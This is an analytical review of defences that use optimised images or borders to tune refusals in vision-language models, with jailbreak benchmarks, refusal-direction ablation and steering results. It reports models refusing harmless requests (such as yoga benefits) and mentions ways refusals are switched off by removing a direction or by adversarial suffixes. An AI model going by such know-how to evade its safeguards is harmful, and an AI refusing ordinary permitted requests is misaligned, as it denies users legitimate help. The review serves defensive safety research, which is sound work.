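| SafeDecoding | 44.6 (44.2) | 2.9 (4.3) | 15.5 (15.2) | 29.5 (29.2) |
| Magic Image | 61.0 (60.0) | 67.0 (66.4) | 88.9 (89.5) | 61.3 (61.3) |

With the recalculated scores, the Magic Image still comes first on the three main models, but its improvement over the undefended Qwen2-VL-7B shrinks from 35.6 points to 26.3. On that model, SCANS is more than eight points better than using no defence by the printed scores, but slightly worse by the recalculated ones.

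SCANS outperformed the Magic Image on LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna, although Xia and colleagues' caption describes the Magic Image as optimal. With SCANS, the model refused 3.1% of borderline requests and 87.0% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.0% and 65.2% with the image. But on LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, SCANS more than doubled borderline refusals, from 14.8% to 33.2%. The Magic Image was the only one of the five methods to improve the average refusal rates for both borderline requests and jailbreaks on every model tested.

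Even that comparison may overstate how well the image works. Self-CD, SCANS and SafeDecoding were designed for text-only models, so Xia and colleagues had to adapt them. They report that some methods then produced disordered replies, which they classified as implicit refusals. This raises a method's refusal rate on both kinds of request, which counts against it on borderline ones. SafeDecoding made Qwen2-VL-7B refuse 69.5% of ordinary questions, which suggests that the adapted version did not work properly on that model. The paper gives no settings for the adapted methods, so readers can't tell how hard Xia and colleagues tried to make each one work.

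One weakness of the score is that it counts a point of jailbreak refusals the same as a point of borderline refusals, however rare or harmful jailbreaks are. For example, the white image raises InternVL2.5-4B's score from 63.7 to 69.9, even though the model answers more than twice as many jailbreaks with the image than without it.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for weighing such trades. If a share π of requests is harmful, the break-even factor is

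k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (change in harmless requests refused / change in harmful requests answered).

Suppose that one request in 100 is a jailbreak and the other 99 are borderline. The white image then prevents about 18.5 refusals of harmless requests and adds about 0.125 harmful answers, so k* is roughly 147. An operator who considers a harmful answer more than 147 times as bad as a false refusal should reject the white image, despite its higher score. Real traffic would give a different figure, because it consists mostly of ordinary questions that hardly any model refuses. The optimised image reduces false refusals on this model without a measurable loss on jailbreaks, so this calculation is unnecessary for it.

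### Requests with the user's own picture

Xia and colleagues tested their noise pattern on requests that include a picture, using MOSSBench. Refusals fell from 14.67% to 0.33% on LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral and from 12.08% to 0% on Qwen2-VL-7B. The prompting method reduced them only to 11.33% and 7.92%. The test included no harmful requests.

The LLaVA figures may also include training examples. Setting aside a fifth of MOSSBench for training leaves 240 of its 300 requests for testing. The Qwen2-VL-7B rates fit a test of 240 requests (29 refusals out of 240 is 12.08%), but the LLaVA rates only fit a test of 300 (44 refusals out of 300 is 14.67%, and one is 0.33%). If LLaVA was tested on all 300, then 60 of those requests had been used to optimise the noise. Eliminating every refusal among those 60 could not account for the drop from 44 refusals to one, so the main result would stand.

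### Whether the answers are any good

A lower refusal rate helps users only if the replies that replace the refusals are useful. On borderline requests, the search for refusal phrases can't show whether a reply answered the question.

Phrase matching also counts some replies as refusals when they have little to do with safety. In one example from Xia and colleagues, a user asks for a travel plan for a family visit. Without the optimised noise, the model declines because it has no personal information and can't browse the internet. With the noise, it offers a plan. That is a better reply, but the original refusal was about the model's abilities, not danger. Some of the reduction in over-refusal may come from cases like this.

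For harmless requests, Xia and colleagues also measured how closely the replies preserved the original meaning. GPT-4o rated the replies with the Magic Image at 87.1, compared with 83.6 for the prompting method and 73.8 for SCANS. The Magic Image also scored highest on a similarity measure based on BERT, an older language model, with 64.3 compared with 61.5 for the prompting method and 50.0 for SCANS. They gave no score comparing two ordinary runs of the unmodified model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference the image causes. They also did not test accuracy, for example with exam questions or mathematics problems. An image could make the model worse at arithmetic without changing the style or topic of its answers.

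### What nobody has tested

All the jailbreaks in these experiments were written or optimised without taking the Magic Image into account. An attacker who knew about the image could search for a prompt that works when it is attached, using gradients if they had the model's weights. Xia and colleagues did not test such adaptive attacks. Their GCG result shows only that the image disrupts many strings optimised for other conditions.

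Xia and colleagues also did not test the preprint's most ambitious proposal, a different Magic Image for each set of values. A test would need at least two groups who disagree about which requests a model should answer, for example on religion or politics. Researchers would optimise an image on each group's labels, then check that the model's refusals follow those labels where the groups disagree and stay the same where they agree.

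Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Magic Image or a test of it on a model released in 2026. Results from Zhang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the findings would hold unchanged on newer models. In three successive generations of Qwen models, a blank image changed refusals of borderline requests by 8, 1 and 28 points. Only the last change, an increase on Qwen3-VL-8B, was statistically significant. On that model, an optimised image would have to offset the 28-point increase before it did better than no image. The model also answers only 2% of plainly worded harmful requests from OR-Bench, so an optimised image could improve little on those, although there is more room for improvement on attacks in disguised formats.

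## How can one fixed input push refusals up for some requests and down for others?

A fixed picture can correct both refusal errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, only if it affects the two kinds of request differently. It is not obvious how it could, because in many chat models a single direction in the internal activations largely controls refusal. A picture that pushed every request the same way along that direction would reduce one error and increase the other.

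### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a request, each layer computes a vector of up to several thousand numbers for every token, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and took the difference between the mean activations:

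r = mean over harmful instructions − mean over harmless instructions

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and each of the last few token positions. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on separate prompts.

They then removed the component along r from every activation, and the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they instead added r at one layer, the models refused harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does, and that the vector may represent something like "harm" or "danger" inside the model.

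Later work complicates this picture. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

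*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests a reason why refusal is so concentrated. Refusals in safety training data often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Training on them pushes the activations for very different harmful requests in nearly the same direction. In experiments on an OLMo model with one billion weights, refusals were harder to disable by removing a single vector when their openings were more varied.

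These studies used text-only models, but a similar direction affects refusals in at least one vision-language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, which describes a defence that optimises a border around the user's image, computed a harmfulness vector for LLaVA-1.5-13B from 470 requests the model consistently refused and 470 harmless ones. They then edited the activation h of the last input token at one layer:

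h_new = h + (s_target − s) r̂

Here r̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, and s is the request's score along it. To increase refusals, the researchers raised every score below the harmful average to that average. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 43.0% to 70.4% on FigStep and from 90.1% to 95.1% on MM-SafetyBench. When they instead lowered every score above the harmless average to that average, the share fell from the original 43.0% to 38.6% on FigStep and from 90.1% to 73.7% on MM-SafetyBench.

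The FigStep gain may be slightly too large because its 43.0% baseline matches the model's resistance rate without a safety prompt. The experiment added that prompt to every request, and elsewhere in the paper the model resists 44.2% of FigStep attacks with it.

The edit moves each request by a different amount, but it isn't selective, because the upward edit would also raise harmless requests to the harmful average. The published results cover only harmful requests. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects refusals in this model, but it doesn't show that moving along the direction can correct both errors.

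### Why the same shift for every request cannot fix both errors

Let s(x) be the score of request x along the refusal direction, and suppose the model refuses when the score reaches a threshold t. If a picture adds the same vector v to every request's activation h(x), the new score is

s′(x) = r̂ · (h(x) + v) = s(x) + r̂ · v

The last term is the same number for every request, so adding v has the same effect as moving t, which reduces one error but increases the other. The one-pixel example had the same problem when a brighter pixel raised both refusal rates.

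In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on three models with seven to nine billion weights. They computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as human. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of each kind.

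Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% at the start. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a terse statement of confusion.

In many of these results the model refused nearly everything, so accuracy had to be close to 50% whichever direction was used. The less extreme results are more informative. One direction made Llama-3-8B refuse 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, so even without near-total refusal, the direction did not separate the two.

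A shift can also change refusals by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness to six models. In five of them, the more a vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it reduced the success of a simple jailbreak, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship. Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction weakened the effect, which suggests that the overlap was a cause. A picture optimised for another purpose could plausibly affect refusals in the same way.

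It is even possible to optimise a picture to imitate a uniform shift. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, chose a vector v for a behaviour and optimised the pixels to minimise

‖h(x, picture) − (h(x, plain picture) + v)‖²

over many prompts x and selected layers. The target adds the same v for every prompt. They made one picture for more refusal and another for less, and measured how much probability the model gave to the refusing option in pairs of answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this score was 64.3 with a plain picture, 83.1 with the first optimised picture and 41.7 with the second. On Idefics2-8B, it went from 52.0 to 94.0 and 23.1. *VISOR++* (2025) extends the same objective to a single picture for several models.

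VISOR shows that a single picture can greatly increase or reduce refusals, but each picture is optimised for only one direction. The pictures also don't reproduce the vectors exactly. On Idefics2-8B, the vector raised the score to 81.7, while the picture raised it to 94.0. Either the picture pushed the model further in the vector's direction or it also did something else, and we can't tell which from the behaviour scores.

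The one gap in the uniform-shift argument is its assumption that refusal depends on a single score. Suppose a model refused only when two scores, a and b, were both positive. It would answer a harmful request at (−0.5, 2) and refuse a harmless one at (2, 0.5). Adding the same shift, (1, −1), to both would move them to (0.5, 1) and (3, −0.5), so the model would refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal make something like this conceivable. None of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had this effect, but they took those directions from average activations and did not search for one that would correct both errors.

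### Making the shift depend on the request

The more direct solution is to add a different vector for each request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do this inside text-only models by replacing the fixed vector with the product of a matrix Δ and the activation h:

h_new = h + λΔh

The number λ sets the strength. A two-step procedure finds a matrix that keeps Δh close to zero for harmless requests and brings it close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

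1. They collect activations for many harmless prompts and find the directions in which those activations hardly vary from zero. These approximately form the null space, the set of directions in which the harmless activations have no component. They restrict Δ to respond only to these directions.
2. Within that restriction, they fit Δ by regression so that it maps the activations of harmful prompts to r.

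For example, suppose activations had two coordinates and every harmless request lay on the first axis, at points like (1, 0). The matrix could then scale the vector r by the second coordinate alone. A harmful request at (1, 1) would receive all of r, a doubtful one at (1, 0.2) would receive a fifth of it, and a harmless one would receive nothing.

Sheng and colleagues compared this with adding r to every request. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks blocked, averaged over seven kinds of attack, and the percentage of safe XSTest questions answered. (For Llama, the blocking rates for the individual attacks average about a point higher than the printed means, and the table uses the recalculated figures.)

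| Model | Jailbreaks blocked: unmodified | Same vector for all | AlphaSteer | Safe questions answered: unmodified | Same vector for all | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 100 | 93 | 92 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 72 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 99 | 98 | 82 | 6 | 79 |

With the same vector for every request, Llama and Gemma answered hardly any of the safe questions. Llama still solved 65% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 81%. Qwen still answered most safe questions, but its score on the same problems fell from 96% to 1%. With AlphaSteer, Qwen scored 95%. Making the shift depend on the request therefore removed most of the trade-off on these models.

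AlphaSteer has a narrower aim than the Magic Image. It tries to leave the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged, so it cannot reduce existing mistaken refusals, and on Gemma these rose slightly. It also needs access to the model's activations on every run, whereas the Magic Image, once optimised, only has to be sent with the request.

### How attention could make a fixed picture selective

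A picture can't multiply activations by a chosen matrix, but it can affect each request differently through attention, the operation by which a token takes in information from other tokens. Leaving out some scaling, attention adds the following to the activation of token i:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The vector wⱼ holds the information available from token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ sets how much of it token i receives. For each token i, the weights sum to 1. Each weight depends on how well a query vector qᵢ, computed from token i, matches a key vector kⱼ, computed from token j.

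In most of these models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If the picture comes before the text, its visual tokens therefore have the same keys and contributions for every request. But the queries come from the user's words, so a harmful request can draw on different parts of the picture than a harmless one.

Suppose one of a picture's visual tokens would raise the refusal score by 2 if it received all the attention, and another would lower it by 2. If a harmful request gives the first token 30% of its attention and the second 10%, the picture raises its score by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If a harmless request gives them 10% and 30%, the same picture lowers its score by 0.4. Real models repeat this over many layers, with several sets of queries and keys in each, so an optimiser has many ways to produce such a difference.

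A picture can also draw attention away from the user's words, because the attention weights sum to 1. Arditi and colleagues found this effect with text, using a fixed jailbreak suffix optimised for Qwen 1.8B. They added it to 128 harmful instructions and examined the eight attention heads (separate units of attention) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction, but with the suffix they attended mostly to the suffix. The refusal score at the last token fell to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high.

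This evidence comes from one suffix on one small model, and the suffix only had to lower refusals. No published study appears to have traced an optimised picture's effect inside a model in this way. A researcher could record refusal scores for harmful and borderline requests with and without the Magic Image. If the picture shifted all the scores by about the same amount, it would be acting like a change in the refusal threshold, at least along that direction. If the scores for the two groups moved apart, the researcher could block attention from the text to the visual tokens and see whether the added separation disappeared.

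### A moved threshold or better discrimination

Without such measurements, the refusal rates still contain some indirect evidence. Signal-detection theory, which studies how well people or instruments tell signals from noise, offers a way to separate a change in threshold from a change in the ability to tell two groups apart. Its main measure is

d′ = z(share of jailbreaks refused) − z(share of borderline requests refused)

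The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose the harm scores of jailbreaks and borderline requests both follow normal curves with the same spread σ, centred on μ_J and μ_B. With a threshold t, the two terms are (μ_J − t)/σ and (μ_B − t)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first cancels t and leaves d′ = (μ_J − μ_B)/σ. A uniform shift leaves d′ unchanged, and better discrimination raises it.

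The threshold's position, measured from the midpoint between the groups, is c = −½ × (the sum of the two z values). A higher c means the model is less ready to refuse.

Xia and colleagues optimised pictures for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL-7B with the full two-part loss and with each part alone. The refusal loss rewards refusing jailbreaks, and the compliance loss rewards answering borderline requests. The table gives the models' refusal rates in per cent, pooled over three test sets of each kind of request. The values of d′ and c are calculated from these rates, assuming normal curves.

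| Model and loss | Borderline refused | Jailbreaks refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no picture | 14.8 | 36.7 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA, compliance loss | 6.3 | 49.4 | 1.52 | 0.77 |
| LLaVA, refusal loss | 7.2 | 55.8 | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA, both | 4.6 | 65.2 | 2.07 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-VL, no picture | 44.5 | 85.3 | 1.18 | −0.45 |
| Qwen2-VL, compliance loss | 26.3 | 79.4 | 1.46 | −0.09 |
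| Qwen2-VL, refusal loss | 38.1 | 85.6 | 1.37 | −0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL, both | 23.5 | 88.2 | 1.91 | −0.23 |

On LLaVA, the full loss nearly triples d′ and barely changes the threshold. On Qwen2-VL, it raises d′ by about 0.7 and makes the model somewhat less ready to refuse. With test sets of this size, the sampling error in each d′ is probably a little under 0.1, so the rise from 1.18 to 1.37 with the refusal loss on Qwen2-VL could be due to chance. The other rises are too large to be explained that way.

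Optimising the picture with one loss at a time gives a sharper test of the uniform-shift account. On LLaVA, using only the refusal loss cut refusals of borderline requests by half, to 7.2%, even though that loss contained no such requests. If the picture had only lowered the refusal threshold enough to refuse 55.8% of jailbreaks, borderline refusals would have risen to about 29%. Using only the compliance loss likewise raised jailbreak refusals without training on any jailbreaks.

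Part of the effect comes from attaching any picture, since a plain white one improved both rates on LLaVA. Each picture optimised with only one loss improved both rates further. Xia and colleagues conclude that each loss works "in a single dimension" and that only the combination improves both rates. Their LLaVA figures don't support this, although the combination does work best.

Qwen2-VL behaves more as if its refusal threshold had moved. The compliance loss lowered both refusal rates, making the model more helpful but less safe. However, a pure threshold change of that size would have reduced jailbreak refusals to about 71%, and they fell only to 79.4%. The two-part loss matters more for this model because it prevents the optimiser from making the model less safe.

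The two kinds of change contrast most clearly in InternVL2.5-4B. A white picture lowered both refusal rates, mostly by changing the threshold: c moved from −0.38 to 0.28, while d′ rose only from 1.95 to 2.15. With the optimised picture, the threshold was almost the same as with the white one (c was 0.25), but discrimination was better, with d′ at 3.28.

d′ could rise even if the model recognised harm no better than before. Xia and colleagues' tests counted any harmless reply to a jailbreak as a refusal, so a picture that made replies vaguer would raise jailbreak refusals but not borderline ones, and d′ would increase. This is less likely to be the main cause, because the picture scored well for preserving the meaning of harmless answers.

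The requests also differ in form. The jailbreaks contain role-play instructions, demands that the answer begin a certain way, or strings of optimised text, while most borderline requests are short, ordinary questions. A picture could reduce both errors by making the model refuse more often when it detects jailbreak wording and less often otherwise. The model might then also answer more harmful questions that are plainly worded. Testing it on the unsafe questions in XSTest could reveal this, because they differ from the safe ones by only a few words, but Xia and colleagues tested only the safe ones.

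## What happens when users send pictures of their own?

A user's own photograph, chart or scanned letter has to stay readable, unlike the standalone Magic Image. An optimised signal must therefore either be blended into the picture's pixels or take up some of its space. A stronger signal can change refusals more but is also more likely to hide something the user is asking about.

UniGuard and ESIII, two defences older than the Magic Image, add one fixed pattern of noise δ to every picture u, as Xia and colleagues did for MOSSBench. Researchers usually set a limit ε on how far the noise may change any pixel. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 32/255 lets the noise make a pixel up to 32 levels lighter or darker. That hardly matters in a photograph of a dog, but faint print that is only 20 levels darker than the paper could disappear. A tighter limit protects the print but restricts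 the changes the optimiser can make.

### UniGuard: making harmful sentences less likely

Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UNIGUARD*, took 574 harmful sentences from an existing dataset and looked for noise that makes a model less likely to produce them. Leaving out the system prompt, the objective is to choose δ to minimise

Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | a + δ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

Here cᵢ is a harmful sentence, and a is a picture already optimised to jailbreak the model. The optimiser uses projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary gradient steps and cuts back any value of δ that exceeds the limit. UniGuard also adds text to the request, either 16 optimised tokens or a handwritten sentence telling the model not to include harmful content.

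The objective contains no refusals, so a vague, polite or irrelevant reply satisfies it as well as a refusal does. It also contains no harmless requests, so only the limit ε protects ordinary use.

The tests reflect this aim. Oh and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 an adversarial picture and text prompts that tend to draw out offensive language, and counted an attack as successful if a toxicity classifier flagged the reply. Adding the noise and the optimised text cut the success rate from 81.6% to 25.2%. In one example, the defended model continues a gloomy passage about Valentine's Day in milder words, which may be an improvement but has little to do with refusing a harmful request.

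With a limit of 64/255, the noise alone lowered the attack success rate to 38.8%, about the same as slightly blurring the picture (39.0%) or compressing it heavily (37.7%). With the limit of 32/255 that Oh and colleagues recommend as a balance, the rate was 53.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from damaging the attacker's picture, which requires no optimisation. The optimised text alone lowered the rate to 56.2%. Combining the noise and text worked much better than using either alone, but the LLaVA-1.5 comparison doesn't include a blurred picture with the same text.

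### ESIII: noise that the model reads as instructions

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, introduced ESIII, which embeds safety instructions in a picture. They start with a blank picture and ask the model to describe it. They then optimise the pixels, within a limit ε, so that the "description" becomes a list of instructions such as "Safety takes the highest priority". If sⱼ is the j-th instruction and d is the request for a description, the loss is

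L(δ) = −Σⱼ log P(sⱼ | d, δ)

When a user sends a picture, the system adds the optimised picture to it pixel by pixel and clips the resulting values to the valid range. It also puts written safety instructions before the user's text.

Unlike the Magic Image's two-part loss, this objective contains no user requests, harmful or harmless. Any balance between the two errors must come from the wording of the instructions, which can tell the model to comply unless a request is clearly malicious. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the acceptance rate for replies to harmless requests varied with the wording, from 81.3% to 91.4% across seven versions of the instructions. The optimisation also uses no photographs, so the tests have to show whether the instructions still work when added to one.

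Those tests gave good results. The table shows the percentage of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests that produced a harmful reply, and the percentage of replies to harmless requests that a checking model accepted. AdaShield is a text-only defence that puts a safety prompt before the request.

| Model | Harmful replies: no defence | AdaShield | ESIII | Harmless replies accepted: no defence | AdaShield | ESIII |
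|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| MiniGPT4-v2-13B | 72.9 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 94.0 | 53.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 97.1 | 36.7 | 97.3 |

On LLaVA, the picture alone reduced harmful replies to 10.5%, while ESIII's written instructions alone reduced them only to 67.3%. Hao and colleagues suggest that text instructions are ineffective against harmful images. That is hard to reconcile with AdaShield's rate of 12.8%, which it achieved using only text. ESIII's written instructions were probably weak, and a fair test would compare the picture with a stronger text prompt.

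Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that the added picture changes some of the information in the user's image. They expect this to hurt most when a user asks about small objects or fine detail.

### DAVSP: a border around the picture

DAVSP, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, puts the signal beside the user's picture instead of on top of it. The method shrinks the picture, centres it and fills the space around it with an optimised border, or visual safety prompt:

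picture sent = m ⊙ δ + resize(u)

The mask m is 1 in the border and 0 inside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the border never overwrites the user's content. The border is 30 pixels wide on each side. On a 336 × 336 pixel canvas, for example, this would leave 276 × 276 pixels for the user's picture, and the border would take up about a third of the area.

The border has fewer pixels than noise over the whole picture, but each can take any brightness because the border doesn't cover any of the picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gives the optimiser more freedom and keeps edges, textures and colours intact. The picture still loses some resolution when it shrinks, though they expect this to matter little because these models routinely resize images. The border and the picture are also separate only at the pixel level. Inside the vision encoder, attention can mix information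 from the border into the visual tokens for the picture. Without some such mixing, there or in the language model, the border could not affect the reply.

DAVSP's second change is to the loss. UniGuard and ESIII both optimise the probability of particular words, which Zhang and colleagues argue can teach a model to sound safe without being safe. In their example, a model protected by noise begins "I'm sorry" and then explains how to hack a bank account. DAVSP therefore also optimises the model's internal activations.

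**1. Find a direction for harmfulness.** This is the harmfulness vector v from the editing experiment described earlier. It is the mean activation over 470 refused harmful requests minus the mean over 470 random harmless ones, scaled to length 1. For a request x with activation h(x), the score s(x) = v · h(x) measures how far the activation lies in the harmful direction.

2. The upper threshold, μ₊, is the average score of the 470 harmful requests, and the lower threshold, μ₋, is the average score of the 470 harmless ones.

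**3. Optimise the border on harder cases.** The training set contains 600 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, chosen because they are challenging, and 100 harmless ones from MM-Vet, a test of general skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic. For each request, the margin loss is

- harmful: max(0, μ₊ − s(x))
- harmless: max(0, s(x) − μ₋)

The border should therefore make the model represent a hard harmful request like one it already refuses. Suppose μ₊ is 4 and μ₋ is 1. A harmful request with a score of 2.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, so the optimiser pushes its score up, and the request adds nothing once its score reaches 4. A harmless request with a score of 2 adds 1 to the loss, and adds nothing once its score falls to 1.

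**4. Add a smaller loss on the reply.** The full objective is

L = L_margin + 0.1 × L_output

where L_output is the cross-entropy of the wanted reply, as in the Magic Image. The activation loss only says where a request should lie along one direction. The output loss also ties the border to what the model writes.

The optimiser repeats this for 1,200 steps with two requests at a time, and the model's weights stay fixed.

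### Why the thresholds matter

Before using the margin loss, Zhang and colleagues tried pushing the scores of harmful requests as high as possible and those of harmless requests as low as possible. They found that this severely damaged ordinary answers, although they give no figures.

Such a loss has no minimum. In the example above, a score of 1 is already typical of harmless requests, and the model would answer the request normally, but the loss keeps falling as the score drops to 0, then to −10 and beyond. Zhang and colleagues say this suppresses the activations that the model needs for a meaningful reply. A plausible reason is that later layers were trained on activations in the usual range. Many models also rescale the activation vector at each layer, so a huge component along v would shrink the rest of the vector, including the parts that represent the user's request.

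With the thresholds, the optimiser stops working on a request once the request's score is typical of its group. It can then use its remaining steps on requests that the model still confuses.

### How the three methods compare

Zhang and colleagues tested all three visual defences on two models. The table gives the percentage of FigStep attacks resisted and the score on MM-Vet, with higher being better for both. AdaShield-S, the fixed version of AdaShield, is a handwritten safety prompt.

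| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-13B: FigStep | LLaVA-1.5-13B: MM-Vet | Qwen2-VL-7B: FigStep | Qwen2-VL-7B: MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 39.2 | 73.6 | 63.2 |
| AdaShield-S, text only | 44.2 | 38.7 | 96.8 | 61.4 |
| UniGuard | 46.8 | 29.9 | 98.0 | 32.0 |
| ESIII | 70.8 | 37.6 | 98.2 | 55.9 |
| DAVSP | 84.2 | 39.1 | 99.2 | 61.6 |

DAVSP resisted the most attacks on both models and preserved more of their general ability than either noise method. The difference is largest on LLaVA, where DAVSP resisted 84.2% of FigStep attacks, compared with 70.8% for ESIII and 46.8% for UniGuard. On Qwen2-VL, all three resisted nearly every attack and differed mainly in how much they reduced general ability. UniGuard cut the MM-Vet score roughly in half.

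DAVSP also came out ahead in most comparisons on MM-SafetyBench, but FigStep is a fairer test because the border's training data came from MM-SafetyBench. FigStep still resembles that data, since both collections include harmful text rendered as an image, so the border may have learned to react to lettering. MM-Vet also favours DAVSP slightly because its 100 harmless training requests came from there, although the test excluded those requests. DAVSP still beat both noise methods on MME, a separate test of perception and reasoning that none of the training requests came from.

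The noise methods score worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Oh and colleagues reported that UniGuard with a noise limit of 32/255 left MM-Vet scores roughly unchanged, including on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Hao and colleagues found that ESIII raised that model's score from 36.8 to 38.1, but in Zhang and colleagues' test it fell from 39.2 to 37.6. The studies used different text prompts and possibly different noise limits. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the older ones they compare it with. The ranking is plausible, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gaps.

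An ablation on LLaVA separates the two changes that DAVSP makes. Each row uses the same handwritten prompt.

| Signal | Loss | FigStep resisted (%) | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Output only | 59.2 | 32.7 | 1522 |
| Noise | Output and activations | 76.2 | 34.0 | 1516 |
| Border | Output only | 67.0 | 37.0 | 1580 |
| Border | Output and activations | 84.2 | 39.1 | 1602 |

The activation loss adds about 17 points of resistance, whether the signal is noise or a border. Changing noise to a border adds about 8 points with either loss. The gains add up, which suggests that the two changes address different weaknesses. The border helps general ability more, raising MM-Vet by four to five points, while the activation loss raises it by one or two. Most of the border's benefit on MME comes from the perception questions, as one would expect if noise makes pictures harder to see.

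The noise in this ablation was trained on the same data as the border, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with UniGuard and ESIII. But the ablation doesn't include a plain grey border or one filled with random pixels. Zhang and colleagues, a different team, found that the colour and size of a blank image alone can change whether some models refuse. So an unoptimised border might produce part of the effect.

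### How much the handwritten prompt contributes

Each visual defence in the comparison also used the AdaShield-S text prompt, so the figures for UniGuard, ESIII and DAVSP measure the combined effect of the image signal and the prompt. AdaShield-S alone is therefore the right baseline for judging what the image adds.

On Qwen2-VL, the image adds little to the prompt. The prompt alone raised resistance to FigStep from 73.6% to 96.8%, and DAVSP raised it to 99.2%. Of FigStep's 500 requests, 16 succeeded against the prompt alone and four against DAVSP. That is probably a real improvement, but most of the gain comes from the prompt, which is a few handwritten sentences and needs no gradients. DAVSP and ESIII differ by only five requests, which could easily be chance.

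On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the prompt raised resistance only from 43.0% to 44.2%. The border then added 40 points. AdaShield's adaptive version, which looks for a suitable prompt for each request, reached 63.4%, still well below DAVSP. The border is therefore most useful when a written warning about a picture's content has little effect on the model.

Compared with the same baseline, the border seems to do no net damage to the abilities MME tests, even though it shrinks the user's picture. LLaVA scored 1818 on MME with no defence, 1538 with the prompt alone and 1602 with the prompt and the border. Qwen2-VL went from 2288 to 2096 and then to 2146. In both cases the prompt caused the whole loss, and adding the border recovered some of it. Noise lowered scores further than the prompt alone did. With ESIII, LLaVA scored 1403 and Qwen2-VL 1991. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the border without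 the prompt, which might score even higher on MME but could resist fewer attacks.

### Why utility scores don't measure over-refusal

MM-Vet and MME test whether a model can still see, read and reason. Their questions are mostly neutral, so a model can keep its score while refusing borderline requests much more often.

AdaShield is a clear example of this in Hao and colleagues' results. It lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score only from 36.8 to 36.3, but on the harmless requests in their MM-SafetyBench test, the share of accepted replies fell from 95.6% to 66.1%. On harmless requests from another dataset, VLGuard, acceptance fell only from 98.0% to 96.6%. Someone who looked only at MM-Vet or VLGuard would conclude that the defence barely made the model less useful.

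The same gap appears with the blank images, which did not affect neutral requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues found that, for harmless questions on the same topics as harmful ones, these images increased refusals from 3% to 36% on Claude and from 4% to 19% on GPT-4o mini.

This matters for DAVSP because its comparison doesn't test borderline requests, and there is little reason to expect good results on them from its training data. The 100 harmless examples come from a test of general skills, and the harmless requests behind the harmfulness vector are a random sample, so the optimiser never has to lower the score of a request that looks harmful but isn't. A photograph of a kitchen knife with a question about sharpening it might lie between the two thresholds, and the margin loss doesn't determine which way the border would push it. The prompt that accompanies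 the border is also a concern because AdaShield's pass rates were so low in Hao and colleagues' tests, although they appear to have used the adaptive version and the fixed one may behave differently.

ESIII has somewhat better evidence, because at least some false refusals lower its accepted-reply rate. But replies that are wrong for other reasons also lower that rate, and the harmless requests may not be borderline. Xia and colleagues' noise was tested only for false refusals. No method that works on a user's own picture has published results for both false refusals and answers to harmful requests, using matched harmful and borderline requests.

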